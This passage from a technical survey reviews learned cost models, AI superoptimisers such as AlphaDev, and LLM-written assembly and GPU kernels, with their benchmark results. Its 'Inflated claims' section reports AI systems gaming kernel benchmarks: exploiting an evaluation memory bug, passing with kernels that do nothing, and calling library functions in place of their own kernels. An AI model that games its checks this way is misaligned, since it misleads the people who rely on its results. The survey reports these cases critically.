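Adams and colleagues trained the model on random programs, which they could generate without limit. In each of five rounds, they timed 32 schedules for each of 10,000 programs, for a total of 1.6 million timings. After each round they retrained the model and used it to pick the schedules for the next, so later rounds concentrated on the kind of schedule the search was likely to choose. AlphaGo Zero's network and search improved each other in much the same way.

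They compared the result with Halide's existing automatic scheduler on 16 real programs that the model hadn't trained on.

| Method | Average gain in speed over the existing scheduler |
|---|---|
| Learned model, keeping one schedule at each step | 50% |
| Learned model with beam search | 75% |
| The same, then timing some of the candidates | 95% |
| The same, also retraining the model on those timings | 135% |
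| Human experts | 70% |

The experts' average gain is low partly because one program's published schedule was poor. Without that program, it rises to 110%. So the model and search alone at best matched the experts, and the scheduler clearly beat them only after hours of timing each program. The old scheduler also considered a much smaller range of schedules, so the learned model doesn't account for the whole gain over it. The new scheduler was still good enough for real use, and Adams and colleagues have merged its core into Halide.

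### When a search exploits a model's errors

Timing the candidates helped so much because a search chooses the lowest predicted time, so it tends to find code whose run time the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 schedules all take exactly 10 milliseconds, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest prediction will be about 8.4 milliseconds, so the search will seem to have found a 16% improvement when there is none. The problem is worse if the model badly misjudges some unusual kind of schedule. If it predicts 7 milliseconds for a schedule that takes 12, the search will pick that schedule whenever it comes across it, which is more likely in a wider search.

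The Halide results are consistent with this. On new random programs like those in the training data, the model's predictions were very accurate and timing the candidates brought no benefit. On real programs, timing raised the average gain from 75% to 95%. Adams and colleagues varied the candidates by making the search occasionally skip its top-ranked option at random. They always included the ordinary search's choice among the schedules they timed, so timing could make the result worse only through noise.

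The model's scores were probably least reliable for unfinished schedules, where it had to ignore the steps not yet scheduled. *ProTuner* (Haj-Ali, 2020) replaced beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo. This search compares complete schedules before committing to each decision, and it outperformed beam search.

### Google's TPU compiler

Run time should be easier to predict on Google's TPUs than on ordinary processors. TPUs don't reorder instructions as they run, and the compiler controls what goes into their fast memory. They also run one kernel at a time, so a program's run time is close to the sum of its kernels' run times.

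Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2020), in *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, trained a network to predict how fast a kernel will run from a graph of its operations. They trained it for two decisions made by XLA, Google's compiler for these chips. The first is tile size, meaning how much of a kernel's output to calculate at a time, because the whole output won't fit in fast memory. A kernel can have up to 500,000 valid tile sizes. The second is which operations to fuse into one kernel. The training data came from about 100 programs and included 25 million timings for tile size and 208 million for fusion.

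Their baseline was the model that Google's engineers had tuned by hand to choose tile sizes. It estimates the time to move the data and the time to do the arithmetic, then uses the larger as the predicted run time. They tested both models on randomly selected programs, then on programs they had picked to be unlike the training set.

| Task | Test programs | Learned | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
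| Tile size: time lost compared with the best tile | Random | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Tile size: time lost compared with the best tile | Unfamiliar | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Fusion: error in predicted time | Random | 4.5% | 31.1% |
| Fusion: error in predicted time | Unfamiliar | 6.2% | 18.1% |

The network easily beat the hand-tuned model on fusion, but that model was a weak baseline because Google had built it to compare tile sizes within one kernel, not to predict how long different kernels take. Kaufman and colleagues had to rescale its output before they could use it. On tile size, the task the hand-tuned model was built for, the network did better on familiar programs and worse on unfamiliar ones.

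When Kaufman and colleagues put the network into the compiler to choose tile sizes, it roughly matched the hand-tuned model on most of the test programs. Three ran a few per cent slower, even though the network had looked more accurate on them. They suspect the training data left out some tile sizes for kernels that had too many to time. The network beat the hand-tuned model on three of four extra programs, and made one translation model 20% faster, but Kaufman and colleagues had picked those four because exhaustive search sped them up the most.

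The network was more useful for saving time on scarce hardware. One tuner tried different fusions on a TPU for 10 minutes. Another spent an hour using the network on an ordinary processor, then tested the most promising fusions on a TPU. With 10 minutes of TPU time, the second tuner found programs that were 1.5% faster on average than the first tuner's, and with only one minute it did no worse than the first did with 10.

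### The order of passes

Kaufman and colleagues could list the valid tile sizes and time many of them, but a compiler's passes can be ordered in too many ways to list. Researchers commonly choose from 124 LLVM passes, which gives about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 45 steps.

CompilerGym is a platform that lets a learning program apply LLVM's passes one at a time and see the result. Its public leaderboard scores methods on 23 small programs by comparing the number of IR instructions left by each method with the number left by -Oz. This count only roughly indicates the size of the machine code and does not directly measure speed.

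In *CompilerDream*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate the compiler. The network takes 56 counts that describe a program, such as its number of branches, and predicts how each pass will change them and how much smaller the program will get. A second network learns to choose passes by training on these predictions, which avoids many real compilations. Most passes don't change the program's size, even when they make a later pass more effective. In one typical run, only 8 of 45 passes changed the instruction count. Deng and colleagues therefore spread each reward over the steps that follow it, which gives the second network more to learn from. The table converts the leaderboard's ratios into percentages.

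| Method | Time per program | Instructions removed, compared with -Oz |
|---|---|---|
| CompilerDream with a short search | 61 seconds | 6.8% |
| An older learning method with a short search | 70 seconds | 6.5% |
| CompilerDream, one attempt | 3 seconds | 6.4% |
| Random search | 2.9 hours | 5.8% |
| Random search | 1 hour | 5.7% |
| Greedy search, which adds the best next pass each time | 169 seconds | 5.2% |

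The times exclude training, which took 25 hours for CompilerDream and used 22 of the 23 test programs. That is about an hour per program, so the fair comparison is with an hour of random search. CompilerDream's gain is then 6.4%, against 5.7% for random search, which involves no learning.

The leaderboard compares methods by time, so it doesn't show how they would do with equal numbers of trials. Deng and colleagues ran one experiment with equal trials, but it compared CompilerDream with an older learned method instead of random search. Both methods picked from the same 50 sequences and could check the same small number of them with the real compiler. On the leaderboard's programs, CompilerDream's choices gave code 3.7% smaller than -Oz, and the older method's choices gave code 2.7% smaller. Trying all 50 would have given code 3.9% smaller.

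The most useful test for a compiler is a single attempt on unfamiliar programs. Deng and colleagues trained CompilerDream on 110,240 solutions to programming contests and tested it on eight other collections of programs. It beat -Oz by 0.6% to 10% on six of them and did about 1% worse on the other two. On most of the collections, it also beat a random search that ran hundreds of trials in a similar amount of time. They did not measure speed, partly because CompilerGym has little support for doing so.

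### Choosing GCC's settings

*WarmTuner* (Qiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did optimise for speed, but on an easier problem than ordering passes. GCC doesn't let users reorder its passes, so WarmTuner only chooses which of 126 optimisation settings to turn on. A network trained on earlier tuning results takes the program's source code and gives each setting a probability. WarmTuner then tries eight combinations at a time on the real program and shifts the probabilities towards those that ran faster than the average of the eight.

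Qiao and colleagues tested each method on 30 small programs, allowing 5,000 seconds per program. WarmTuner's code ran 1.73 times as fast as GCC's -O3 on average. The best rival, GroupTuner, reached 1.67, a difference small enough to be chance. Random search reached 1.54 and beat one of the more sophisticated tuners. Learning from earlier results mainly saved time, since WarmTuner had already reached 1.62 after 1,250 seconds. Giving its network information about the source code seems to have mattered less. In a test on 20 programs, a version without this information did better on nine when given the full time.

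Part of the gain over -O3 comes from -ffast-math, a setting WarmTuner can turn on that lets GCC reorder floating-point arithmetic in ways -O3 doesn't allow. WarmTuner used it in its best result for a short numerical program, which ran 4.9 times as fast as with -O3. Comparing the tuners with each other is reasonable if they all had the same settings available, but -O3 with -ffast-math would have been a fairer baseline for measuring the speedup. Most of the numerical programs in the test have only about 200 lines, and 5,000 seconds is 83 minutes, so tuning for that long makes sense only for code that will run a great deal.

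## Models that generate machine code for ordinary processors

WarmTuner and CompilerDream choose among optimisations that compiler engineers have already written. Models that write the machine instructions themselves have beaten GCC and Clang on many short programs, and most of the reliable gains have come from changing how the program does the calculation. Models that only rewrite the compiler's instructions gained very little in one careful test but a surprising amount in another.

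### Superoptimisers without neural networks

Superoptimisers are an older alternative to these models. In 1987, Massalin wrote a program that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one computed the required function. It first ran each candidate on a few test inputs, which eliminated nearly all of them. To find the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1), a programmer would normally write comparisons and jumps, but Massalin's program found a way to do it on a Motorola processor with four arithmetic instructions and no jumps. The first instruction doubles the number, which moves its top bit into a flag, and that bit is 1 only for negative numbers. The other three build the answer from the flag and from whether the doubled number is zero.

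The number of candidates grows so quickly that this kind of search stops at about a dozen instructions. STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken built at Stanford in 2013, searches at random instead. It starts from some program, makes a small change such as swapping two instructions, and computes

cost = errors on the test inputs + estimated run time.

STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. It keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so with β = 1 a change that adds 2 to the cost is kept about 14% of the time. This lets the search pass through wrong programs before reaching a better correct one.

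### AlphaDev

DeepMind's AlphaDev is the most direct transfer of AlphaZero's method to machine code. It had far more computing power than the 2022 superoptimiser that also used neural networks and tree search. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues used AlphaDev to write routines that sort three, four or five numbers (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). A program that sorts a large array splits it into smaller and smaller pieces, so it calls these short routines many times.

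As in the 2022 system, each move in the game adds one instruction, and a neural network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. The state consists of the instructions written so far and the contents of the registers and memory after those instructions run on test inputs. The reward depends on how much of the output is correct and on either the program's length or measured run time. AlphaDev's network makes separate estimates for correctness and speed, so the team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The team also ruled out some pointless moves by hand, such as two comparisons in a row.

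| Numbers to sort | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, best human design |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 42 | 46 |

The saving for three numbers comes near the end, when the program has to output the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B ≤ C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), compared this to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a famous move that looked like a mistake.

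DeepMind translated the routines into C++, and LLVM's developers accepted them into libc++, LLVM's version of the C++ standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues published timings for three processors and three types of number. Sorting five numbers took 59–79% less time than with the old routine. Sorting 262,144 numbers took between 2.8% less time and 1.2% more, with an average saving of about 0.9% over the nine combinations.

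Even the large gains on short arrays came mostly from removing jumps, rather than from AlphaDev's shorter programs. For four numbers, AlphaDev's program had 28 instructions, the same as an existing human design, yet the new library routine took 57–75% less time than the old one. The old code used jumps. A processor guesses which way each jump will go and loses perhaps 15 cycles when it guesses wrong, which happens often if the numbers are in random order. The new code avoids this guessing by using conditional moves, which copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. The human designs in the table also used conditional moves, and libc++ could have adopted them years earlier. AlphaDev's contribution is therefore fairly measured by the one to four instructions it saved in the table.

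AlphaDev made larger improvements on routines where length is a poor guide to speed. For a routine that accepts up to five numbers, and so needs jumps, longer programs tended to run faster. AlphaDev's versions of three such routines took 4–6% less time than the human ones. On a programming contest problem, it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. Its program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12% less time. LLVM's inlining rule, which uses size as a stand-in for time, would wrongly favour the human solution.

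Mankowitz and colleagues also built a random search in the style of STOKE and gave it at least as much computing power as AlphaDev. The search failed to find the best sorting routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a nearly optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed lengths and needed less computing. AlphaDev did better only on the routines with jumps.

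### The reply from plain enumeration

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, showed that the fixed-length sorting routines can be found without a neural network. Their search adds one instruction at a time and tracks what each partial program does to every possible ordering of the input. A program made of copies, comparisons and conditional moves is correct for all inputs if it sorts every ordering, and there are six orderings of three numbers and 120 of five.

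The search is fast because it drops nearly all partial programs. If two of them leave the registers in the same state for every ordering of the input, it keeps only one. It also drops any program that has overwritten the last copy of one of the numbers, because that number can't be recovered. The most useful shortcut is to count how many different orderings remain. With three numbers, putting the second and third in order reduces six orderings to three. The fastest version of the search drops any program that leaves more orderings than the best program one instruction shorter. This can discard good solutions, but it made the basic search hundreds of times faster.

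| Numbers to sort | Enumeration on an ordinary computer | AlphaDev on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 17.5 hours |

Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers and timed each one. Each has 11 instructions, not counting the six that move numbers between memory and registers, but their times on the test ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds, slower than nearly 1,500 of the others, and an ordinary C++ version compiled by Clang took 6.6. Inside a full quicksort, the gap between the best program and AlphaDev's shrank to under 4%. In Cassio Neri's earlier *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), a straightforward C++ routine ran about 6% faster than AlphaDev's.

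A two-week computation proved that no program with 19 instructions, not counting those that access memory, can sort four numbers. The minimum is 20, or 28 with the memory instructions, so the human design that AlphaDev matched was already as short as possible.

So learning wasn't needed for the results that made AlphaDev famous. But Ullrich and Hack's search works only because they knew a lot about sorting, and almost none of its shortcuts would carry over to another problem. They also tried general tools, including several constraint solvers and STOKE. None of these found code to sort more than three numbers, and STOKE failed even at three. AlphaDev found code to sort five with much less help specific to sorting, and the same system then learned other tasks.

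One of AlphaDev's tasks was decoding a compact number format in which the top bit of each byte shows whether another byte follows. The obvious code tests that bit with one instruction and clears it with another. AlphaDev found that a single instruction, adding −128, clears the bit and sets a flag if the bit was set. Its routine was about three times as fast as the human one on inputs with a single value. Mankowitz and Michi also report a 30% gain on part of a widely used hashing function.

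Experts beat AlphaDev at sorting by building their knowledge of sorting into a search designed for that one problem. A compiler would need a general method, since it can't have a specialist for each routine. But AlphaDev didn't produce programs as long as ordinary functions, and Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that the approach runs into limits as programs grow.

### SuperCoder

A language model has already trained on a great deal of code, so it doesn't have to start from random instructions. *SuperCoder* tested 23 language models on programs that contain loops and average 130 lines of assembly. The researchers collected 8,072 C programs from coding contests, compiled them with gcc -O3, and kept 200 for the final test. Each model received the C source and gcc's assembly and had to write a faster assembly version.

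They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning. The reward is 0 if the new program fails any test. Otherwise, it is the old run time divided by the new one, so cutting the run time from 12 milliseconds to 8 gives a reward of 1.5. Returning gcc's code unchanged gives a reward of about 1, much better than the 0 for a fast program that fails a test. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests led to a smaller average speedup, 1.38× compared with 1.46×.

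| Model | Passed all tests | Average speed-up over gcc -O3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.00× |
| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 1.13× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.5% | 1.22× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× |
| SuperCoder (Qwen after training) | 95.0% | 1.46× |

The averages count a wrong or slower program as 1.00×, because a user could go back to gcc's version. DeepSeek-R1 produced no speedup because its answers contained analysis instead of code. SuperCoder reached 1.93× when it wrote eight versions of each program and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. For comparison, switching gcc from no optimisation to -O3 made the same programs 2.65 times as fast.

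SuperCoder outperforms gcc only when it starts from gcc's assembly. Given only the C source, it produced no programs that compiled, and the other models tested also did much worse without the assembly. This is the clearest evidence so far against Musk's forecast that AI will skip the compiler, although it comes from 2025 models.

Some of the speed-up comes from changes that gcc's default settings rule out. In about a quarter of the programs, Claude Opus 4 removed a security check that detects certain memory errors. A programmer can turn off the same check with a compiler option. In the main published example, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with the single instruction popcnt. This is an improvement, but gcc doesn't use popcnt by default because its output has to run on any 64-bit x86 processor, and the oldest ones don't have that instruction.

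The distribution of the gains is also strange. Claude Opus 4 got 103 of the 200 programs right, and the other 97 count as 1.00×. The median speedup over all 200 is still 1.58×, so all but two or three of the correct programs must have run at least 1.58 times as fast as gcc's. It seems unlikely that gcc missed that much in almost every one of 103 unrelated programs. More likely, they all share a fixed overhead that the rewritten versions avoid. The researchers couldn't isolate which changes produced the speedup.

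### Changes at three levels

A later study used programs from the same contest collection and got much smaller gains from rewriting assembly. Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, built ACCLAIM, a system in which language models can rewrite a program's C source, LLVM IR or assembly. A guiding model decides which level to work on next and when to run each part of Clang, and another model writes a script that generates test inputs. All the models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team tested both the full system and the rewriting models restricted to a single level, comparing the results with clang -O3 on 100 programs. Each version could make up to 72 attempts per program.

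| Levels the model could rewrite | Average speed-up | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly only | 1.03× | 1.01× | 1.16× |
| IR only | 1.04× | 1.02× | 1.24× |
| C source only | 1.18× | 1.12× | 2.98× |
| All three (ACCLAIM) | 1.25× | 1.10× | 16.97× |

In the SuperCoder test, the same model averaged 1.22× on assembly with a single attempt. The compilers, machines and programs differed, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap. The smaller figure is more plausible because Clang and GCC are hard to beat on choice of instructions. If it is right, SuperCoder's average overstates what its model learned to do.

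ACCLAIM's average depends heavily on one program, which finds a path through a grid and became 1,384 times as fast. The other 99 averaged a speedup of about 1.16×, and three-quarters of the programs gained 16% or less. ACCLAIM did slightly worse than the source-only version at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the evidence for working at three levels comes mostly from the few programs with enormous gains. Mikek and colleagues also chose contest problems whose fastest and slowest solutions differed by at least 10%, which made speedups more likely.

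The grid program reserved memory separately for each row, and ACCLAIM replaced this with one request for the whole grid. On a grid with 1,000 rows, that saves about 1,000 requests, which can't explain a 1,384-fold gain. Most of the gain must have come from ACCLAIM's other changes, which included a simpler search through the grid.

Another example shows more clearly why source-level changes can be so powerful. A program counts all the 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to k. With k = 1,000,000, its inner loop repeats about 19 million times. The total can also be calculated one binary place at a time. For the numbers from 0 to 7, half have a 1 in any given place, so each of the three places contributes 4 and the total is 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the source code to use this method, which takes about 20 steps for a million numbers. When it worked on the IR, it replaced only the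 inner loop with a bit-counting operation, which LLVM then compiled to handle several numbers at once. That is a good improvement, but the program still has to visit every number.

ACCLAIM found some better instructions. In one program, the model replaced 7 × x with 8x − x, which needs only a shift and a subtraction, and this made the program about 9% faster. LLVM can make the same replacement, but its cost model rejected it there, a mistake that better cost estimates could fix. However, changes to IR and assembly together contributed only about 2% to the average, compared with 22% for changes to the source.

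Correctness explains part of this difference. At each level, about half of the model's rewrites passed the tests: 54% for source, 45% for IR and 48% for assembly. But the model wrote two versions at a time, and at least one was correct in 85% of the source rounds and only 57% of the assembly rounds. Mikek and colleagues note that assembly makes up just 0.08% of The Stack, a popular dataset of code for training models, while C and C++ make up 13%. Better training could raise the share of correct assembly, but it wouldn't create more room for improvement in programs that Clang already compiles well, and they think that includes most programs.

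### Facts that the compiler lacks

*Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on optimisations that depend on what a program means. A common case involves overlapping arrays. Suppose a function contains a loop that computes `a[i] = b[i] + 1`. If `a` starts one place after `b` in memory, each result becomes the next input, so calculating four elements at once would give wrong answers. The compiler has to allow for this, or check for it while the program runs. A model that looks at every place where the program calls the function may find that the arrays never overlap. It can then add `restrict`, a C keyword that promises this, so the compiler can safely calculate several elements at once without the check.

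The benchmark has 100 purpose-built cases and 20 from scientific computing projects. Some cases involve data that is always sorted, or loops that amount to a well-known operation such as a running total. The models edited the C or C++ source in a single attempt, without feedback. The baseline was the fastest of Clang's ordinary -O3 build and builds with link-time or profile-guided optimisation, a stronger comparison than *SuperCoder* or ACCLAIM used.

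| Model | Correct edits | Correct and at least 5% faster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's correct edits made the median program 2.1 times as fast. For the three strongest models, the largest typical gains came from supplying simple facts about memory and loops, such as that arrays don't overlap, rather than from recognising whole algorithms. GPT-5.6 Sol's median speedup from such facts was 3.1×. A single keyword can produce a large gain if it gives the compiler a fact it couldn't infer, and the compiler still chooses the instructions. As with Kreinin's limit of 20,000, that fact may later become false, in this case if someone calls the function with overlapping arrays.

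Jiang and colleagues included a case only if they already had a solution at least 5% faster than the baseline. The benchmark therefore measures how well models find such speed-ups when they exist, not how common they are. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 86.6% on the purpose-built cases to 67.0% on real code, and the median speed-up from correct edits to real code was between 1.04× and 1.29×, depending on the model.

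Newer models have replaced all those tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the assembly experiments with one as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol. A repeat would probably find far fewer wrong programs, because GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly all of its source edits right, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about half right on a different set of programs a year earlier. Better instructions alone seem less likely to make the programs much faster. The most useful test would give a current model the assembly for the same programs, remove the security checks from the baseline, and let the compiler use every instruction the processor has.

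## Models that generate GPU kernels

In the more careful tests on CPUs, models that rewrote a compiler's output gained very little, probably because Clang and GCC already choose instructions well. Compilers for GPUs are younger, and models that write a kernel's low-level code have beaten some of them by wide margins. The best evidence comes from a system in which GPT-6 Astra does the whole job of the Triton compiler, producing kernels that run at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. Earlier reports on AI-written kernels often claimed much larger speedups, but many depended on weak baselines or on tests that the models had found ways to cheat.

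### Short programs that run for months

A GPU kernel suits direct generation because it is short and self-contained. It usually reads a few arrays and writes to another, so a tester can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The programmer often knows the array sizes in advance, so the model only has to write good code for those sizes.

*KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by a team at Meta, reports that the company's advertising models make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day, and that slightly faster kernels save it millions of dollars. It also reports that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one kind of chip, and that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

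Each GPU generation also adds instructions that compiler engineers have to support by hand. NVIDIA's GPUs run thousands of threads in groups of 32 called warps. The threads copy data from large, slow global memory into small, fast shared memory or registers, and pass it to Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of two matrices. A good kernel keeps the Tensor Cores busy while the next data arrives and rarely makes threads wait for one another. The H100 and then the B200 changed both the Tensor Core instructions and the best way to supply them with data, so a compiler tuned for one chip can easily fail to use the next one's full capabilities.

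### From Triton to PTX

In Triton, the programmer writes Python-like code that describes what to do with one tile of the data. The compiler decides which thread handles which numbers, when data moves, where threads wait and which instructions to use. It translates the code through a series of intermediate representations, ending with PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. NVIDIA's assembler then turns the PTX into machine code for a particular chip and assigns the physical registers. A model that writes PTX therefore replaces most of the compilation process but still relies on NVIDIA's assembler.

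Costa and colleagues call their system the Triton AI Compiler. It takes a Triton kernel and produces PTX with no IR in between. Every run has a fixed contract, which sets:

- the values that the programmer fixed when compiling the kernel, such as the dimensions of the arrays
- the way the program launches the kernel, including the number of threads and the order of the arguments
- the GPU that will run it.

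The new PTX must replace Triton's output with no other changes to the program, and it must give the same results for every allowed input, within a small rounding tolerance. The model therefore can't gain speed by changing the task, as Kreinin's programmer did by cutting a filter from 5×5 to 4×4. A kernel for another array size or GPU needs a new search.

A search goes like this:

1. The model reads the Triton source and the contract and writes a first version in PTX. It can consult the PTX manual and some general advice on optimising GPU code.
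2. A test environment assembles the code, checks it for memory errors and runs it on random inputs, some of them chosen to cause overflow or loss of precision. It compares the answers with Triton's and times the kernel.
3. The model reads these results and the measurements from NVIDIA's profiler, identifies the main bottleneck and plans a fix. The fix may alter a few instructions or divide the work among the threads in a completely different way.
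4. Several copies of the model each write a patch. A patch can become the starting point for the next round only if it passes the checks and makes the kernel faster.

The search stops when it has used up its budget, which was $15 for most of the harder kernels.

For their baseline, Costa and colleagues followed the advice in Triton's official tutorials, rewrote the kernels where they found a faster Triton version, and removed boundary checks that the fixed sizes made unnecessary. They then tried many settings for each kernel on each GPU and kept the fastest. This tuning makes the baseline a strong test of the compiler, but it excluded Triton's experimental features and hand-written assembly, so the fastest existing code for the same job may be faster.

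### Results on 22 kernels

The main test used 12 common kernels on three NVIDIA GPUs, the L40S, the H100 and the B200. FP16 and FP8 are number formats that use 16 and 8 bits.

| Kernel | Speed relative to tuned Triton |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ReLU, SiLU and SwiGLU, which apply a small formula to each number | Within about 1% |
| RMSNorm and RoPE | At most 1.04× and 1.05× |
| Matrix times vector | 0.98× to 1.15× |
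| Softmax | 1.08× to 1.29× |
| Convolution | 1.17× to 2.23× |
| Matrix multiplication, FP16 | 0.83× on the H100, about 1× on the others |
| Matrix multiplication, FP8 | 1.61× on the H100, 1.15× on the L40S, about 1× on the B200 |

The elementwise kernels in the first row spend most of their time waiting for memory, so better instructions can't help much. Convolution has more to gain because a 3×3 filter slides across an image one pixel at a time, so two neighbouring positions share six of their nine inputs. Triton loads all nine each time, while the generated kernels reuse the shared ones. An appendix gives 3.17× for FP8 convolution on the L40S, but the main text gives a maximum of 2.23×, so the appendix figure is probably a mistake.

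On the H100, Triton multiplied FP8 matrices with instructions that produce 64 columns at a time, although the chip has a version that produces 256. The generated kernel used the 256-column version and synchronised less often. Triton's developers could probably add both optimisations to their compiler, which would reduce the generated kernel's lead.

Costa and colleagues also tried ten kernels from recent research papers on the B200. The largest speedup, 3.34×, was for BitDelta, a way of storing the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. Attention kernels sped up by 1% to 55%, and the two kernels from the training methods Lion and Dion had speedups of 1.00× and 0.97×.

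To check whether the model was translating the source or reproducing memorised PTX for well-known kernels, Costa and colleagues generated random kernels of about 150 lines that compute nothing recognisable. The system translated all of them correctly. They also wrote a kernel called ReLU whose comments specified a different function, GELU, and a matrix multiplication that subtracted instead of adding. The model translated the code as written in both cases.

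Models have only very recently succeeded on ordinary matrix multiplication. With the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed in FP16, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it, at 1.00. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, never produced a kernel that passed the checks. Newer models may gain little on this kernel because Triton already handles it well, but GPT-6 Astra reached only 0.83 on the H100, so it can still miss optimisations that the conventional compiler finds.

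These results support Musk's forecast more than the assembly experiments did. Given only C source, the 2025 models in *SuperCoder* produced no programs that compiled, whereas GPT-6 Astra started from Triton source and often produced faster kernels than the compiler did. However, a 150-line kernel is much smaller than a whole program, and the system accepted these kernels because they passed random tests. When Costa and colleagues also required a proof of correctness, several became slower than Triton's.

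### How to decode one-bit weights

The BitDelta kernel shows what the model finds. It multiplies a matrix by weights of +1 or −1, each stored as one bit (1 for +1, 0 for −1). The Tensor Cores need FP16 numbers, so the kernel must first decode the bits.

Triton implements the source code as written. It extracts each bit b, calculates 2b − 1 as a whole number, converts the result to FP16, writes it to shared memory and later reads it back for the Tensor Cores, even though the result can only be −1 or 1.

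In FP16, +1 and −1 look like this:

| Number | Bits |
|---|---|
| +1 | 0011110000000000 |
| −1 | 1011110000000000 |

The weights 1 and −1 differ only in the first bit, which holds the sign, so the generated kernel builds them without arithmetic. It starts with a constant that holds two copies of the number 1 in a 32-bit register, aligns the stored bits with the two sign positions, and sets both signs with a single logic instruction to produce two weights at once.

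The kernel also rearranges the multiplication so that the weights can load directly into the memory that the B200's Tensor Cores read, without passing through shared memory. It prepares one batch of weights while the Tensor Cores process another, and takes bigger steps through the data.

An ordinary compiler could make the first of these changes if it had a rule for detecting values that can only be ±1, and a Triton programmer could probably write the sign trick in the source. But the direct route to the Tensor Cores' memory depends on choices that Triton leaves to its compiler. Most of the 3.34× speedup seems to come from making all these changes together, which is hard for a compiler that makes each decision in a separate pass.

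### When the search pays for itself

Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds at almost no cost, so a $15 search has to earn its money back in faster runs. Suppose a workload costs W dollars of GPU time with Triton's kernel. With a kernel s times as fast, it costs W/s, which saves W(1 − 1/s). The search pays for itself when the saving is greater than $15, or

W > 15 / (1 − 1/s).

Costa and colleagues ran the search five times on each of four kernels on the B200, which gives a fairer estimate of s than a single run that could be lucky.

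| Kernel | Average speed-up | Workload at which a $15 search pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, FP8 | 2.004× | $30 |
| FlashAttention, FP16 | 1.236× | $79 |
| Matrix multiplication, FP16 | 1.023× | $667 |
| SwiGLU, FP16 | 1.000× | Never |

At $4 an hour, $79 buys about 20 hours on one GPU and $667 buys about a week. Any company that serves a popular model spends that much quickly. But both figures cover only the time spent in that kernel. If attention takes a fifth of a program's time, the whole program has to cost about $390 to run before the search is worthwhile.

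The five runs also varied considerably, with FlashAttention speed-ups of 1.26×, 1.08×, 1.21×, 1.26× and 1.37×. The headline figure of 1.37× is the best of these. A user can also run the system five times and keep the best kernel, but that costs $75 instead of $15. Raising the speed-up from the average of 1.236× to 1.366× saves another 7.7% of the original bill, so the four extra runs pay for themselves once that bill exceeds about $780.

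The 240 configurations in maderix's argument about combinations would cost $3,600 at $15 each, less than the cost of a week of an expert's time. Someone still has to write the Triton kernels, check the results and repeat the searches when the hardware changes.

### Inflated claims

*KernelBench* (2025) is the usual test of whether models can write kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, the model gets some PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement. When the benchmark came out in February 2025, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

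That same month, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's version of C++ for GPUs. In its report, the company claimed to have sped up 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× and some kernels running at least 50× faster. It advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100× in the announcement.

Outsiders soon tried to reproduce the numbers and couldn't. One of them found that the system had exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code, which let it avoid some of the correctness checks, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana AI admitted this within days, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

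*KernelBench v0.1*, published later by the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the common tricks. Some kernels do nothing, but they pass because the checker reads its answer from memory that still holds the correct result. These kernels can look almost infinitely fast. Other submissions contain a CUDA kernel that the program never calls, using a library function instead.

The most thorough check so far is *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta. They gave seven models from spring 2026 one prompt per task with no feedback, sampled five answers and kept the fastest correct one. They also changed the usual scoring in two ways.

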